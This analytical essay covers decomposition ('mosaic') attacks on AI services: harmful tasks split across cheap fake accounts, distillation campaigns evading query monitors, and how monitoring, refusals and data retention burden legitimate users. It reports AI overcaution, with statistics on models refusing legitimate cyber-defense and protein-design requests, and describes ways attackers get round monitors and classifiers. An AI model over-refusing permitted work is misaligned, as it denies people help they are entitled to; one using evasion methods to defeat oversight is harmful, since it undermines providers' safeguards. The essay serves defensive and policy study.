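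The argument is better supported if it assumes that attackers can open new accounts for almost no money. In February 2026, Anthropic reported that three Chinese AI companies had used about 24,000 fraudulent accounts for more than 16 million exchanges with Claude, and that the proxy services behind them replaced banned accounts with new ones. A University of Cambridge index tracks what sellers charge for the text-message verifications that fake accounts need on more than 500 social media and commercial platforms. Prices start at about 8 cents, according to Min (2025), in *Cheap online fake accounts make misinformation a ‘thriving underground market’, study finds*. AI services may check new users more strictly than those platforms, but attackers can also buy resold access, and the provider can learn little from a reseller's account about who is sending the requests. Martin (2026), in *UK cyber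 agency seeing ‘marked rise’ in AI-driven attacks*, quotes the UK's National Cyber Security Centre on attackers who use "illegal API resellers".

Cheap accounts can sometimes be linked, though. Anthropic traced the campaigns partly through internet addresses, and some of the accounts shared payment methods and timing. In the formal argument, such a trace counts as part of the records, and it helps only if it groups the attacker's accounts together. It may also group people who have done nothing wrong. *Fingerprinting the Dispatchers behind Distributed Model Extraction* (Khilar, 2026) finds that the timing of requests can show that accounts share machinery, but not why they share it.

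*The Limits of Query Monitoring against Distributed Model Extraction* derives a similar limit for distillation with a different argument. Suppose that in some share π of weeks, a group of honest users sends the same kind of queries as a campaign. A monitor that raises a false alarm in at most a share α of normal weeks can then catch the campaign at most α/π of the time. If such a group appears in one week out of ten and the provider accepts false alarms in 1% of weeks, the monitor catches at most 10% of campaigns. One operation that Anthropic discovered may come close to this worst case. It relayed almost 300,000 requests from real customers through 5,380 accounts in ten days, or about six per account per day. Because the requests came from real customers, much of the traffic may have looked like ordinary use.

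### What escapes the result

These limits hold only while the service has no independent evidence about who combines the answers and no control over what happens to the answers. Sun and colleagues list several measures that would change these conditions.

Reliably linking accounts that belong to the same person would help the most, because a monitor could then count pieces for each person instead of each account. A service could link accounts through verified payment details, reputation, or credentials that prove a user is a single person without revealing who they are. Partial linkage can also help. In the distillation research, a monitor that started with 30% of a campaign's accounts could identify almost all of the rest, although the researchers gave it the number of accounts to find and chose its thresholds with hindsight. Linkage would probably help less with a split task, which involves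 far fewer accounts and requests.

A service can instead make accounts harder to open. If every new account requires a deposit, a waiting period or a document check, an attacker who spreads five pieces over five accounts must meet that requirement five times, and again for each blocked account they replace. Text-message checks alone would hardly slow anyone down, since they cost only 8 cents each. Stronger requirements also discourage honest newcomers and take away some of their privacy.

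With scoped authorisation, a service gives each customer only the abilities that their stated work requires. A drill repair firm might have permission to ask about batteries but not about motors or sensors. Its account could then never supply all the information needed for the robot, and an attacker would have to obtain permission for several unrelated kinds of work. This breaks the symmetry in the formula, because two people who send the same words can now have different permissions.

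A service can also control how people use its outputs. If it runs the code it writes inside its own isolated environment and returns only the results, the user never receives code to combine elsewhere. The service may also see when someone combines the pieces, which it could not learn from the requests alone. But this doesn't work for most written answers, because a user who has read an explanation of sensor calibration can use it anywhere.

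## What does suspicion cost legitimate users?

Attackers are so rare that nearly everyone a misuse monitor flags is likely to be innocent. Suppose a service has a million users, ten of whom are attackers, and its monitor catches 90% of attackers and wrongly flags 0.1% of everyone else. The monitor flags nine attackers and about 1,000 innocent people, so fewer than one flag in a hundred is correct. For half of the flags to be correct, it could flag only nine innocent people, a false positive rate of about 0.0009%.

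The harm to those 1,000 people depends on how the service responds to a flag, which can range from asking a question to closing the account. They are unlikely to be a random sample of users, because people in some jobs make the same requests as an attacker.

### Whose work looks suspicious

Security staff have to understand the attacks they defend against, so they word a question about how malware survives a restart just as someone writing it would. Biologists often need to handle something harmful to develop a treatment. Anthropic's *Improving Fable 5's biology safeguards* (2026) gives the example of captopril, a drug for high blood pressure that scientists developed by isolating the parts of snake venom that make blood pressure crash. A chemist may need to know how a toxic gas forms in order to prevent an accident. Journalists who investigate a fraud ask how it works, and translators and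 content moderators handle threats and propaganda that other people wrote. Someone in one of these jobs may send such requests all day, so a monitor that adds up evidence over time could rate that person as more suspicious the longer they work.

The best measurements come from security and biology. Campbell, Kale and colleagues (2026), in *Defensive Refusal Bias*, analysed 2,390 legitimate prompts from the US National Collegiate Cyber Defense Competition, in which students defend live computer systems against professional attackers. The models refused 12.2% of the prompts overall. Claude 3.5 Sonnet refused 19.5%, GPT-4o 10.2% and Llama 3.3 70B 6.6%. The models refused 43.8% of requests for help hardening a system (closing its weaknesses before an attacker can use them) and 34.3% of requests about analysing malware. They refused none of the requests about reading logs, which rarely involve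 the vocabulary of attacks.

These models date from 2024, and Campbell and colleagues counted vague advice as a refusal, so the figures are weak evidence of how often current models refuse to help defenders. The models were least helpful with some of the most urgent work, and that pattern is more informative than the overall rate.

*RefusalBench* (Weidener, Brkić and colleagues, 2026) tested 19 models in May 2026 on 47 sets of three protein-design requests. The requests in each set differed only in the protein. The table shows how often some of the models refused.

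| Model | Ordinary human protein | Protein from a high-risk pathogen | Toxin, or protein from a tightly controlled organism |
|---|---|---|---|
| Kimi K2.6 | 91.5% | 97.0% | 95.3% |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | 76.6% | 96.2% | 100% |
| GPT-5.5 | 57.9% | 51.9% | 87.7% |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 32.9% | 91.9% | 100% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 3.8% | 2.6% | 17.0% |
| Grok 4.20 | 3.0% | 54.0% | 81.7% |

Claude Opus 4.7 refused more than twice as many requests about ordinary human proteins as Opus 4.5. It couldn't improve on the most sensitive requests, because Opus 4.5 already refused them all. Almost all the Claude refusals had the same stated reason, which suggests a fixed filter rather than a judgement about each case. The filter seems to have depended on the type of task as well as the protein. For ordinary human proteins, the four Claude models refused 10.1% of requests to predict a structure but 83.6% of requests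 to design an enzyme.

Protein design is an unusually sensitive part of biology, so these rates don't apply to biology questions in general. Even the requests in the last column had a legitimate research purpose, so a model that refused all of them may have been wrong to refuse some. Grok and Gemini refused 100% and 96% of a separate set of openly harmful requests, so a model can refuse such requests without turning away most ordinary research. The test did not include pieces of a disguised plan, so it can't show whether the stricter models would have stopped more of them.

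False refusals do more damage when an agent is doing the work, because an agent may stop where a person could rephrase the question. If a task has 20 steps, a safeguard wrongly refuses 1% of steps independently, and any refusal ends the task, about 18% of tasks will fail (1 − 0.99²⁰).

### Complaints about deployed models

Constantin (2026) reports in *No AI model is fully resistant to bioweapon queries, Cisco found* that Claude blocked researchers from the US Centers for Disease Control and Prevention during a hantavirus outbreak. In May 2026, the forum user pell wrote in *Claude Flags Hantavirus Vaccine Questions as Security Risk* about asking how Claude would develop a hantavirus vaccine. Claude Opus 4.7 paused the chat with a notice that its filters "occasionally pause normal, safe chats".

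Complaints increased after Claude Fable 5 launched in June 2026. Understanding AI's *Anthropic’s Fable is the most locked-down public model we’ve ever seen* reports that, at first, even the question "What is protein?" triggered a switch to a weaker model. Silicon Canals reports that Andrej Karpathy, who had recently joined Anthropic, called the safeguards "a little too trigger-happy for launch".

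Anthropic deliberately launched Fable 5 with almost all biology questions blocked, because the alternative was to hold back the whole model for weeks or months while it refined the classifiers. According to Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026), the classifiers block a "safety margin" of probably harmless requests on purpose, and the company made this margin much larger than for any earlier model. Later in June, after Amazon researchers found a way around the cybersecurity safeguards, Anthropic added a classifier that blocked their technique more than 99% of the time but also flagged routine coding and debugging more often.

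In August, Anthropic retrained the biology classifier and reported about 85% fewer switches to a weaker model. This mainly helped students, healthcare professionals and people with everyday health questions. Requests about virology, toxicology and molecular design still went to the weaker model. Anthropic doesn't count those switches as false positives, because it considers the requests dual-use and means to block them. A company's false positive rate can therefore fall sharply without helping a virologist working on a vaccine.

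### What a flag leads to

Asking for a purpose burdens innocent users the least, since they only have to write a sentence or two. But current models may be more likely to refuse people who explain themselves. In Campbell and colleagues' data, the models refused 21.8% of prompts in which students mentioned that they were authorised, for example by writing that they were on the defending team, compared with 11.6% of other prompts. When the researchers reworded the refused prompts to remove these statements, the refusal rate for the group fell from 21.8% to 13.7%, though some of that drop may have come from asking again. Mentioning authorisation did not appear to help the students, perhaps because attackers often make the same claim.

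A less specific answer may satisfy someone who is just curious, but a specialist usually needs the missing detail. It can also mislead users who don't know that the model has held something back, so they may not look for help elsewhere. Silicon Canals reports that Fable 5 originally gave weaker help to people developing advanced language models without telling them. After a backlash, Anthropic told Fortune (2026) that flagged requests would visibly go to Claude Opus 4.8 and that software customers would receive a reason.

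When a service switches someone to a weaker model, their loss depends on the gap between the two models. A student who asks about cell division may not notice the difference. A security professional loses most of the benefit of the newer model because, according to Anthropic, Fable 5 performs about as well as Opus 4.8 on cybersecurity tasks when its classifiers are on. *Claude’s Benchmark Problems* reports that the switching also kept independent testers from fully evaluating Fable 5, and that the fallback rate was 100% on the ProgramBench benchmark.

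A user whose request is refused outright has to rephrase it, find another source or do without. The delay can be serious for someone responding to a break-in. Users may also change honest work to avoid the filters. In its guidance on Claude Sonnet 4.5, Anthropic warned software developers that encoded data and the codes that identify changes to a program could set off its classifiers, and advised them to avoid biology where they didn't need it.

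Human review takes longer and exposes users' private material, but it can prevent worse mistakes. In the base-rate example, the monitor flags about 1,009 people, and reviewing them at 15 minutes each would take roughly 250 hours. If reviewers recognised all nine attackers and cleared 95% of the innocent people, about 50 innocent people would still be under suspicion, and attackers would make up 15% of the remaining cases instead of 1%. That might justify monitoring the 59 remaining accounts more closely, but hardly closing them all.

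Suspension is the worst outcome for legitimate users because they also lose access for work unrelated to the suspicion. Anthropic closed the accounts of scientists described in its September 2026 misuse report although it had found no concrete case of harmful intent, according to Common Dreams. The company said it had erred on the side of caution.

A suspended or blocked user needs to know what the service objected to before they can contest the decision. The notice that interrupted the hantavirus question offered an older model and a way to send feedback, but sending feedback doesn't necessarily get a decision reconsidered. OpenAI's *Offering Zero Data Retention for frontier models* (2026) describes an appeal for business customers who use Private Safety Processing, the company's system for monitoring across requests without letting staff read them. The customer receives the full alert,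 while OpenAI learns only the type of activity and its severity. To appeal, the customer can choose to share more information with OpenAI. An innocent company may therefore have to give up some of the privacy it chose the system for to show that it did nothing wrong.

### Keeping and reading histories

A monitor can connect requests only if someone stores them, so even people it never flags lose some privacy. Their prompts may contain medical details, unpublished research or a client's secrets. Stored text can leak, and courts or governments can demand it. Forrester's *How Fable 5 And Mythos 5 Change AI Security, Data Retention* describes safety monitoring and "potential government visibility" as "now adjacent concepts".

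Many businesses had contracts for zero data retention, under which the provider keeps no prompts or answers after processing a request. When Anthropic introduced its 30-day retention rule in June 2026, these businesses had to accept storage or stay with older models. Some independent testers withheld their unpublished test questions from Fable 5 because the questions would be stored. According to Anthropic's *Data retention practices for Covered Models*, most consumers saw no change because the company already stored their conversations.

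The reversal that CX Today reported in September only partly undid this rule. Anthropic's *Covered Models* still gives 30 days as the default for Fable 5.2 and Mythos 5.2, which the company released in November. The table compares these terms with OpenAI's terms for companies that build software on its models.

| | Anthropic, strongest models | OpenAI, access through software |
|---|---|---|
| Default | Keeps prompts and answers for at least 30 days | Keeps logs, which may include prompts and answers, for up to 30 days |
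| Zero retention | Temporary option for eligible businesses using Fable models internally | Available with OpenAI's approval, but OpenAI can exclude certain models for a particular customer |
| Who can read the text | A small group of approved reviewers, for example after an automated flag, with every access logged | Staff may read flagged text if OpenAI has moved a customer to "Safety Retention" to deal with a severe risk |
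| Storage under the customer's control | Enterprise Frontier Safeguards, which Anthropic is introducing in phases from autumn 2026 | Private Safety Processing |

Keeping the text in storage the customer controls protects it from the provider's staff, but software still scans all of it and the customer still has to keep a history. Deleting the text after 30 days limits the damage from a leak, but an attacker can wait until the record of earlier requests is gone.

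A flag can extend storage beyond 30 days. Anthropic says in its general policy that if its classifiers flag a chat as breaking the rules, it keeps the chat for up to two years and the classifier's scores for up to seven. If the service in the base-rate example had this policy, about 99% of the people whose data it kept longer would be innocent. They would lose the most privacy because of a mistake they might never hear about.

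### Does narrow monitoring keep the cost small?

A provider can reply that it needs strict monitoring only for a few subjects where misuse could kill many people, so most users will never notice it. Anthropic's figures for its classifiers on chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons support this. *Constitutional Classifiers* (2025) reports that the first version raised refusals by 0.38 percentage points in a sample of 5,000 conversations, or about 19 conversations. *Constitutional Classifiers++* (Cunningham, Wei and colleagues, 2026) reports that a later version flagged 0.05% of real traffic. These figures include any correct flags, so the share of harmless traffic affected may be lower.

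As in Sun and colleagues' traffic, however, the rate can be much higher than average for the people most affected. If people who work on those subjects send 1% of the traffic and receive all the flags, an overall rate of 0.05% means that the classifier flags 5% of their requests. A biologist who sends 40 requests a day would be interrupted twice a day.

Monitoring is also hard to keep narrow as models improve. Anthropic said that Fable 5's safeguards switched users to a weaker model in under 5% of sessions at launch. That limit is 100 times the 0.05% figure, but the two aren't directly comparable, because a session can contain many exchanges and one flag is enough to count it. Fable 5's classifiers also covered far more, including much of ordinary biology and cybersecurity. When a model can give experts significant help across a whole field, a provider may no longer be able to separate a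 few catastrophic questions from the rest.

The 0.05% rate is also for a classifier that judges each exchange within its own conversation, so it doesn't include the extra refusals needed to stop attacks spread over several conversations. Stopping those attacks would mean refusing many honest users who ask for the same pieces, as Sun and colleagues showed for a service that can't see who combines the answers.

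## How have governments handled harmless facts that are dangerous together?

American courts have mostly let government agencies withhold harmless facts that might become dangerous in combination. The argument for withholding them is the *mosaic theory*, which draws on a basic idea in intelligence work that items of little use separately can reveal something important when an analyst puts them together. David Pozen's *The Mosaic Theory, National Security, and the Freedom of Information Act* (2005) gave the first detailed account of how agencies use the theory. An agency that relies on it withholds each item because it can't stop an adversary from combining them after release. A model provider is in much the same position when it refuses a harmless question because of what someone might build with the answer.

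### Three court decisions

In *United States v. Marchetti* (1972), a federal appeals court held that the CIA could check the writing of Victor Marchetti, a former employee who had signed an agreement not to disclose classified information, before he published it. The agency could remove classified information that was not already public, provided it replied within 30 days. If Marchetti challenged a deletion, a judge could decide only whether the agency had classified the item and whether it was already public, not whether it deserved to be secret. Chief Judge Haynsworth reasoned that judges lacked the context to decide that, because the importance of one item often depends on many others, and a fact that "may seem trivial to the uninformed" could matter a great deal to someone who knew the context.

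Judge Craven agreed with the outcome but objected to a flat rule against reviewing classification. He would have presumed that the agency was right and made the challenger prove otherwise by clear and convincing evidence. Later events suggest why some review is useful. According to Haynsworth in *Alfred Knopf Inc v. Colby*, the CIA asked for 339 deletions from a book by Marchetti and a co-author. It later dropped about half of them.

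In *Halkin v. Helms* (1978), 27 people and organisations that had opposed the Vietnam War sued, alleging that the National Security Agency (NSA) had intercepted their international messages. They argued that the agency could at least admit or deny this without revealing how it intercepted messages. Judge Robb replied that even an admission or denial would give an adversary useful information. For example, if a foreign government had exchanged messages with ten of the plaintiffs and learned that the NSA had intercepted its messages with six of them, it might work out which circuits the agency monitored by comparing the routes of those messages with the routes of its messages with the other four.

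Robb compared modern intelligence work to "the construction of a mosaic" and held that courts owe such claims of secrecy "utmost deference". The judges read the classified evidence themselves, but the plaintiffs' lawyers could not, and the plaintiffs had no case without an answer from the NSA. Judge Bazelon, who wanted the full court to rehear the case, warned that the government could now shield unlawful surveillance from any court. He pointed out that Senate hearings had already made much of the surveillance public, and that the trial judge, who had heard the secret testimony, saw no danger in confirming some of the interceptions.

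The Supreme Court adopted similar reasoning in *CIA v. Sims* (1985). Two people had used the Freedom of Information Act (FOIA), which lets anyone request government records, to ask who had carried out research for MKULTRA. From 1953 to 1966, this CIA programme paid for research on controlling human behaviour, and some researchers drugged people without their knowledge. The agency named 59 institutions that had agreed to be named but withheld the names of 21 others and all 185 researchers.

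The Court held that the researchers were "intelligence sources" protected by a 1947 law. It also let the CIA withhold the names of the remaining institutions, because someone familiar with the research could often identify the researchers from a university's name. The Court reasoned that the director, unlike judges, knew "the whole picture".

Justice Marshall agreed with the result but thought this definition of a source far too broad. FOIA has a separate exemption for classified information, under which a court must check that the agency classified it properly. According to a Department of Justice summary, the CIA had declassified this information years earlier, which probably explains why it relied on the 1947 law instead. The ruling therefore let the agency withhold harmless items without having to show that they were properly classified.

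### Classifying a compilation

The executive branch has its own, narrower rule on combined information in section 1.7(e) of Executive Order 13526, *Classified National Security Information*, which President Obama signed in December 2009. Officials may classify a compilation of unclassified items only if it reveals an additional association or relationship. That association or relationship must meet the order's standards for classification, and the individual items must not already reveal it.

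Suppose a government laboratory publishes a staff directory but keeps secret which five of its engineers are developing a new sensor. A table that grouped their names would reveal the connection, so an official could classify the table and leave the directory public. If a press release had already named the five as a team, the table would reveal nothing more, and the official could not classify it for that reason.

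The order's general standards limit the rule further. The government must own, produce or control the information, and the official must be able to identify or describe the damage that disclosure could cause. If there is significant doubt about the need for secrecy, the information stays unclassified. Officials may not use classification to hide lawbreaking or avoid embarrassment. The order was still in force in August 2026, when the office that oversees classification issued new appeal procedures under it (ISOO, 2026).

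Under section 1.7(e), an agency protects the combination and leaves the pieces public, while under the mosaic theory it withholds the pieces. Protecting only the combination does less harm to everyone else, but it works because the agency holds the compiled table. In a decomposition attack, the attacker combines the pieces where the provider can't see, so the provider can often withhold only the pieces.

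### Pozen's critique and the case for deference

Pozen calls the mosaic theory "essentially valid" but objects to the way agencies and courts apply it. Jaffer (2010), in *The Mosaic Theory*, similarly considers the theory uncontroversial as a description of the world, but says agencies usually offer it as an argument for taking some action.

Pozen's most serious charge is that mosaic claims are unfalsifiable. To show that a record is harmless, a requester would have to prove that no adversary holds other items that would make it harmful. The requester can't know what adversaries hold, and the agency may not know either. In *Sims*, the Supreme Court suggested that explaining a refusal could help a foreign intelligence service, so an agency has a reason not to say which other items would make the record harmful. A judge who accepts that reason can't tell a well-founded claim from a mistaken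 one.

He also finds that the theory can be applied too broadly and abused. Almost any record could help reveal something sensitive when combined with others, so the theory sets no limit on what an agency can withhold. An agency can use the same argument to hide a blunder as to protect an informant.

Pozen also sees a conflict with FOIA. The law presumes disclosure, puts the burden of justifying secrecy on the agency and requires courts to decide for themselves whether an exemption applies. Congress strengthened this review in 1974, overriding President Ford's objection that judges lacked the expertise. If courts accept a mosaic claim because they lack the expertise to assess it, they shift the burden back to the requester.

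The theory had received little attention for years, but Pozen found that agencies asserted it more aggressively after the attacks of 11 September 2001. In 2003, for example, an appeals court let the Justice Department withhold the names of people it had detained after the attacks, partly because terrorists might use a full list to reconstruct the investigation. The trend seems to have continued after Pozen wrote, since the secrecy researcher Charles Davis described a range of agencies using the theory to refuse requests in a later interview with Defense Media Network. Pozen recommends that courts examine mosaic claims more closely, even though precedent is against doing so.

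The government has a reasonable case that judges should defer to agencies. An agency can compare a record with thousands of others, while a judge sees one dispute. The Supreme Court noted in *Sims* that foreign intelligence services are skilled at deducing sources' identities from details that look unimportant. Its example was an obscure Eastern European technical journal that anyone could buy, but that might lose its value as a source if the CIA's subscription became known. The Court also feared that informants would stop talking if there were even a small chance that a judge would later name them. Finally, withholding a record by mistake is easier to correct than releasing one, because a released record can't be taken back.

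These are good reasons to be cautious about releasing records, but weaker reasons for judges not to examine the claims. The judges in *Halkin* read secret evidence, and Craven's proposal would have left the agency with a strong advantage. A court could ask an agency to explain in private what association it fears an adversary would discover, much as section 1.7(e) already requires an official to identify one before classifying a compilation. This would expose the least supported claims, but it would not help when the danger depends on something only the adversary has.

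### An article assembled from public sources

Mosaic cases usually concern information that an agency holds. In 1979, the US government went further and tried to stop the magazine *The Progressive* from publishing an article on how hydrogen bombs work. Its author, Howard Morland, had no security clearance and had pieced the article together from published material, interviews and visits to weapons plants. The government argued that it could suppress even information from public sources if combining it made it dangerous enough.

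Judge Robert Warren temporarily banned publication of the article in March 1979. He reasoned that a mistaken ban would seriously damage press freedom, but that mistakenly allowing publication could contribute to nuclear war. He also found that the article contained important ideas that were not public, so his ruling doesn't establish that a court may ban a compilation of purely public facts.

In September, a newspaper in Madison published a letter by Charles Hansen, a computer programmer who had studied the subject independently. The government then dropped its case, so no higher court settled the question. The magazine published the article that autumn.

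Hansen's letter shows that suppressing one compilation does little good if the pieces are public and other people know how to assemble them. Model providers have the same problem with subtasks that ask for textbook facts. Refusing them may slow an attacker down, but the attacker could find most of the same information in a library.

### Two totals and one salary

Statistical agencies face a version of this problem that they can describe exactly. Suppose a company's database gives out total salaries but never an individual's pay. Someone asks for the total for all 12 people in a department and gets $780,000. They then ask for the total for the 11 people who joined before March and get $698,000. Only one person joined later, and that person earns

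$780,000 − $698,000 = $82,000

Both questions are ordinary requests for statistics, and neither answer alone reveals anyone's pay. A rule against totals for fewer than five people would allow both questions, because the groups have 12 and 11 members.

The database could instead keep a record of past queries and reject a new one if the answer, combined with earlier answers, would reveal one person's salary. This stops the subtraction if the database can link both questions to the same person. Two colleagues who ask one question each can still pool the answers. To prevent that, the database has to treat all its users as one person, so it will reject the second question even when the user asking it knows nothing about the first.

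A *privacy budget* avoids the need to guess which queries someone will combine. The database adds random noise to each total, and each answer uses up part of a fixed allowance. In differential privacy, a common choice is noise with an average size of

largest possible effect of one person / ε

Here ε is the part of the budget that the answer uses. If no salary exceeds $200,000 and ε is 0.1, the noise averages $2 million in size. The difference between the two noisy totals would then be off by about $3 million on average, which would hide an $82,000 salary. The noise would also make the total for a 12-person department useless, but for a company of 10,000 people with a payroll of $650 million, the error would be only about 0.3%.

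The budget has to be limited because noise averages out. Someone who could ask for the same total 100 times, with fresh noise each time, could average the answers and cut the typical error to about a tenth. With a total budget of 1, the database answers ten such questions and then stops. All users who might share answers have to draw on the same budget, so honest researchers can use it up and leave none for others. The US Census Bureau used this approach for the 2020 census, after its staff found that they could reconstruct individual records by combining tables from the 2010 census.

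Noise works well here because honest users and attackers want different things. It hides the fact about one person that an attacker wants but preserves the fact about thousands of people that a researcher wants. In a decomposition attack, the attacker wants the same answer as someone who sends a matched benign request. When Glukhov's group adapted differential privacy to language models in 2024, randomly withholding answers therefore hindered both equally.

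### How far the comparison with language models holds

Glukhov and colleagues did not discuss the legal theory when they named their attack "Mosaic Prompts" in 2023, but the two closely resemble each other. In both cases, someone has to judge an item without knowing what the recipient already has or plans to do with it.

An official can read an agency's fixed collection of records and ask which combinations would reveal a secret. DNA suppliers also have a list to check orders against, though it is incomplete. The biggest difference with a language model is that it writes a new answer to almost any question, so its provider can't review the possible answers in advance, let alone their combinations.

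A foreign analyst who obtains ten harmless records still has to understand them, fit them together and act on the result. A model can also help with all of that work, and can write and correct code. Rules about which facts to release would have done little to stop the 2025 espionage campaign, because Claude mainly supplied labour. Glukhov and colleagues add that if a model's answers go straight to software such as an e-mail program, the software may combine permitted outputs into something harmful, so the user may not need to know how the pieces fit together.

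Most of the facts in a model's answers are already public. *Marchetti* does not allow the government to suppress such facts, and Executive Order 13526 covers only information that the government owns, produces or controls. A private company may refuse to repeat public facts, but it can't claim that they are secret.

A model provider has one advantage over a government agency, in that it gives each answer to one account and can keep a record of it. Once an agency releases a record, it has to assume that every adversary has it, along with everything the agency released before. If a provider can link an attacker's accounts, it can withhold the last piece from that attacker alone.

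## How should a model answer a request that might be one piece of a harmful plan?

A model that can't tell who is asking should give the answer that would work out best if everyone who might send the same request received it. This is the *policy view*. When thousands of people send the same words in the same context, the model can't tell them apart, so its choice works like a rule for all of them. It can still estimate how many are likely to be attackers, how much an answer would help the others, and how much harm it would add.

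### A rule for a single request

Let p be the share of senders who would use the answer for harm. The policy view then says to answer if

(1 − p) × benefit > p × added harm

Benefit is how much the answer helps an honest sender. Added harm is how much more harm an attacker can be expected to do with the answer than without it.

Suppose again that the wheeled robot is forbidden, that an answer is worth 1 unit to an honest person, and that answering an attacker adds 1,000 units of harm. If one in 100,000 people who ask about batteries is an attacker, the average benefit of answering is almost 1 unit and the average harm is 0.01, so the model should answer. A request for code that steers a two-kilogram robot away from walls with one infrared sensor is much rarer. If one in ten people who send it is an attacker, the average benefit is 0.9 and the average harm is 100, so the model should refuse.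 Refusing is better only if the added harm from answering an attacker exceeds about 100,000 units for the battery question, or 9 units for the steering code.

The harm a model adds by answering is the difference between the harm that would happen with its answer and the harm that would happen without it, so it can be small even when the plan is terrible. OpenAI (2025) used this reasoning in the October 2025 version of its Model Spec, the public document that describes how its models should behave. That version allowed models to translate or reformat some material they would refuse to write, because the user already has the text and many other tools could do the same job.

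The model can also choose something between a full answer and a refusal. Suppose one sender in 100 is an attacker. A full answer is worth 1 unit to an honest sender and does 200 units of harm if the sender is an attacker, while a general explanation is worth 0.6 and does 20. The average value per request is 0.99 − 2 = −1.01 for the full answer, 0.594 − 0.2 = +0.394 for the explanation, and 0 for a refusal. The explanation is the best of the three, provided it leaves out what the attacker needs, which the partial refusals in Liao and colleagues' experiment often failed to do.

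Any rule the model follows has to keep working once people know about it. *Open Problems With Claude's Constitution*, a commentary posted on the forum LessWrong, discusses a user who claims to be a nurse. If the claim works, word spreads and other people start making it. The commentary recommends trusting a long chat history that credibly belongs to a nurse, but not a bare claim in the first message.

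Suppose 10,000 honest people and 10 attackers ask about sensor calibration, and 500 of the honest people mention that they teach robotics. If the model answers only people who mention teaching, all 10 attackers can claim to teach too. Attackers then make up about 2% of the people who get an answer, compared with 0.1% of everyone who asks, and the model has refused 9,500 honest people without stopping any attackers. By the same logic, OpenAI instructed its models not to write political arguments tailored to one person, even for a user who wanted to test their own views, because anyone could pretend to be the person they hoped to manipulate.

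### Which piece does the harm?

Added harm is hard to assign when an attacker needs several answers. Suppose the finished robot does 900 units of harm, and any two of the answers about torque, batteries and sensors are useless without the third. The first two answers then add no harm, and the third adds all 900 units. A model following the rule would refuse whichever question came last, whether it was about sensors or batteries, even though the wording of each question is the same in any order.

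Within one conversation, this does little damage, because the model can check its earlier answers and refuse whichever request would complete the set, much as Shen and colleagues' monitor is meant to do. Across separate sessions, the model has to guess what each sender already has. If it assumes that each sender has nothing yet, it counts no harm from any piece and answers all three requests. If it assumes that each sender already has the other two pieces, it counts a harm of 900 against every piece, or 2,700 in total for a plan that can do only 900. It may then refuse three groups of honest users when refusing one group would have stopped the attack.

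Using probabilities removes the dependence on order. The added harm of a piece becomes the harm of the finished plan, times the chance that the attacker gets the other pieces, times the chance that they can't find this one elsewhere. If the finished plan's harm is 900, and the attacker has a 50% chance of getting each of the other two pieces and an 80% chance of not finding this one elsewhere, the piece adds 900 × 0.25 × 0.8 = 180.

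Estimating the harm of answering one request is circular, because the harm depends on the attacker's chance of getting the other pieces, and that chance depends largely on how the same model answers other requests. If the model answers everything that looks ordinary, the chance is close to 100%, and answering any one piece does nearly as much harm as the whole plan, unless the attacker could find that piece elsewhere. If the model reliably refuses one piece that the attacker can't get elsewhere, answering the others does almost no harm.

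Another fix is to assign each piece a share of the harm. In 1953, the mathematician Lloyd Shapley proposed dividing what a group produces by averaging what each member adds over every possible order of joining. Three pieces can come in six orders, and each piece comes last in two of them. The last piece adds the full 900, so each piece's share is 900 × 2/6 = 300.

That is a poor guide to which questions to refuse, though it may be a fair way to divide blame. Suppose 499 honest people and one attacker ask for each piece. Refusing a piece loses 499 units of benefit and, on this accounting, prevents 300 units of harm, so the model answers all three and the attacker does 900 units of harm. Refusing just one piece would have prevented all of that harm and lost only 499 units of benefit. If the robot did 1,800 units of harm, each share would be 600. The model would then refuse all three pieces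 and lose 1,497 units of benefit, although refusing one would still have been enough. An attacker can also shrink the shares by splitting the task into more pieces. With 30 pieces, each share of the 900 units is only 30.

Judging the set as a whole avoids these mistakes. Before any request arrives, the developer decides whether stopping the plan justifies withholding one piece and, if so, which piece honest users would miss least. If that is the sensor question, and 10 honest people ask it, refusing it loses 10 units of value and prevents a loss of 900, so the model refuses it in every session and answers the other two, whatever the order. Sun and colleagues' ideal monitor would also withhold the least requested piece, but a model could follow this policy without a record of past requests.

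The developer has to make this choice in advance because every copy of the model has to withhold the same piece. If one session refused the sensor question and another refused the battery question, the attacker could keep asking until they had all three answers. The developer also needs a list of harmful plans and their pieces, and any such list has gaps and dangers. Withholding the piece that the fewest honest people want achieves nothing if the attacker can get it from a textbook or another company's model. It may then be better to withhold the piece that is hardest to find elsewhere, even if more honest people want it.

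### What developers tell their models

Anthropic's constitution, which sets out how its Claude models should think and behave, encourages them to think in terms of policies instead of single replies, including when someone splits a harmful task into innocuous chunks. This advice is useful when few honest people need the requested piece, but less so when thousands ask for it, because the best policy for such a common request, considered alone, is usually to answer it.

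OpenAI's 2025 Model Spec relied more on what the user reveals. It told the model to assume good intentions and help with an ambiguous request unless something else ruled it out. If the user stated an illegal purpose, the model was to refuse, even if it would have given the same information in another context. For example, the model would give the volume of a spherical bomb to a user who only asked for the number, but not to a user who wanted help building the bomb and needed the number to buy enough explosives.

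Refusing to calculate the volume of a sphere for a user who has stated a harmful plan prevents almost no harm, since anyone with a calculator can work it out. Refusing also barely inconveniences honest users, so the policy rule gives little reason either to help or to refuse. OpenAI's reason for refusing was that helping would be an "implicit endorsement" of the plan. An attacker who splits a task carefully won't state the purpose, though, and OpenAI told its models never to question users about their intent in order to decide whether to refuse.

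OpenAI's 2025 guidance for dual-use subjects was to give neutral facts but leave out detailed steps, calculations and strategic insights that could increase the risk of harm. This limits how much any one answer can help an attacker, but an attacker may need only neutral facts from each answer. OpenAI openly accepted some of this risk. For example, a model could tell a shopkeeper which shoplifting methods to look out for, although a thief could use the same list. OpenAI called such cases "an issue of human misuse rather than AI misbehavior".

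OpenAI revised its Model Spec on 29 October 2026. The new version has a subsection called "consider context carefully". According to Newsroom America's *OpenAI Updates Model Spec Around Five Core Values* (2026), it explains how a model should use conversations, memories and other evidence to understand what people intend. Mowshowitz, in *OpenAI Updates Its Model Spec* (2026), finds the two versions similar in philosophy and practice. On Mowshowitz's reading, models should use a person's history to adjust their answers, but shouldn't overgeneralise from it or let it override the details of a request.

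The revised text also warns against a model that "privately decides what someone 'really' wants". OpenAI is concerned there about paternalism towards ordinary users, but a model that inferred a hidden plan from scattered questions would be doing something similar. Mowshowitz complains that many of the new examples have obvious answers and so don't teach a model what to do in difficult cases. An ordinary question that might be part of a harmful plan is one of those cases. The guidance also describes how OpenAI wants its models to behave, which may differ from how they do behave. Cornelißen (2026), in *OpenAIs Model Spec regelt jetzt das Erinnern*, quotes the company's admission that its production models "do not yet fully reflect the Model Spec".

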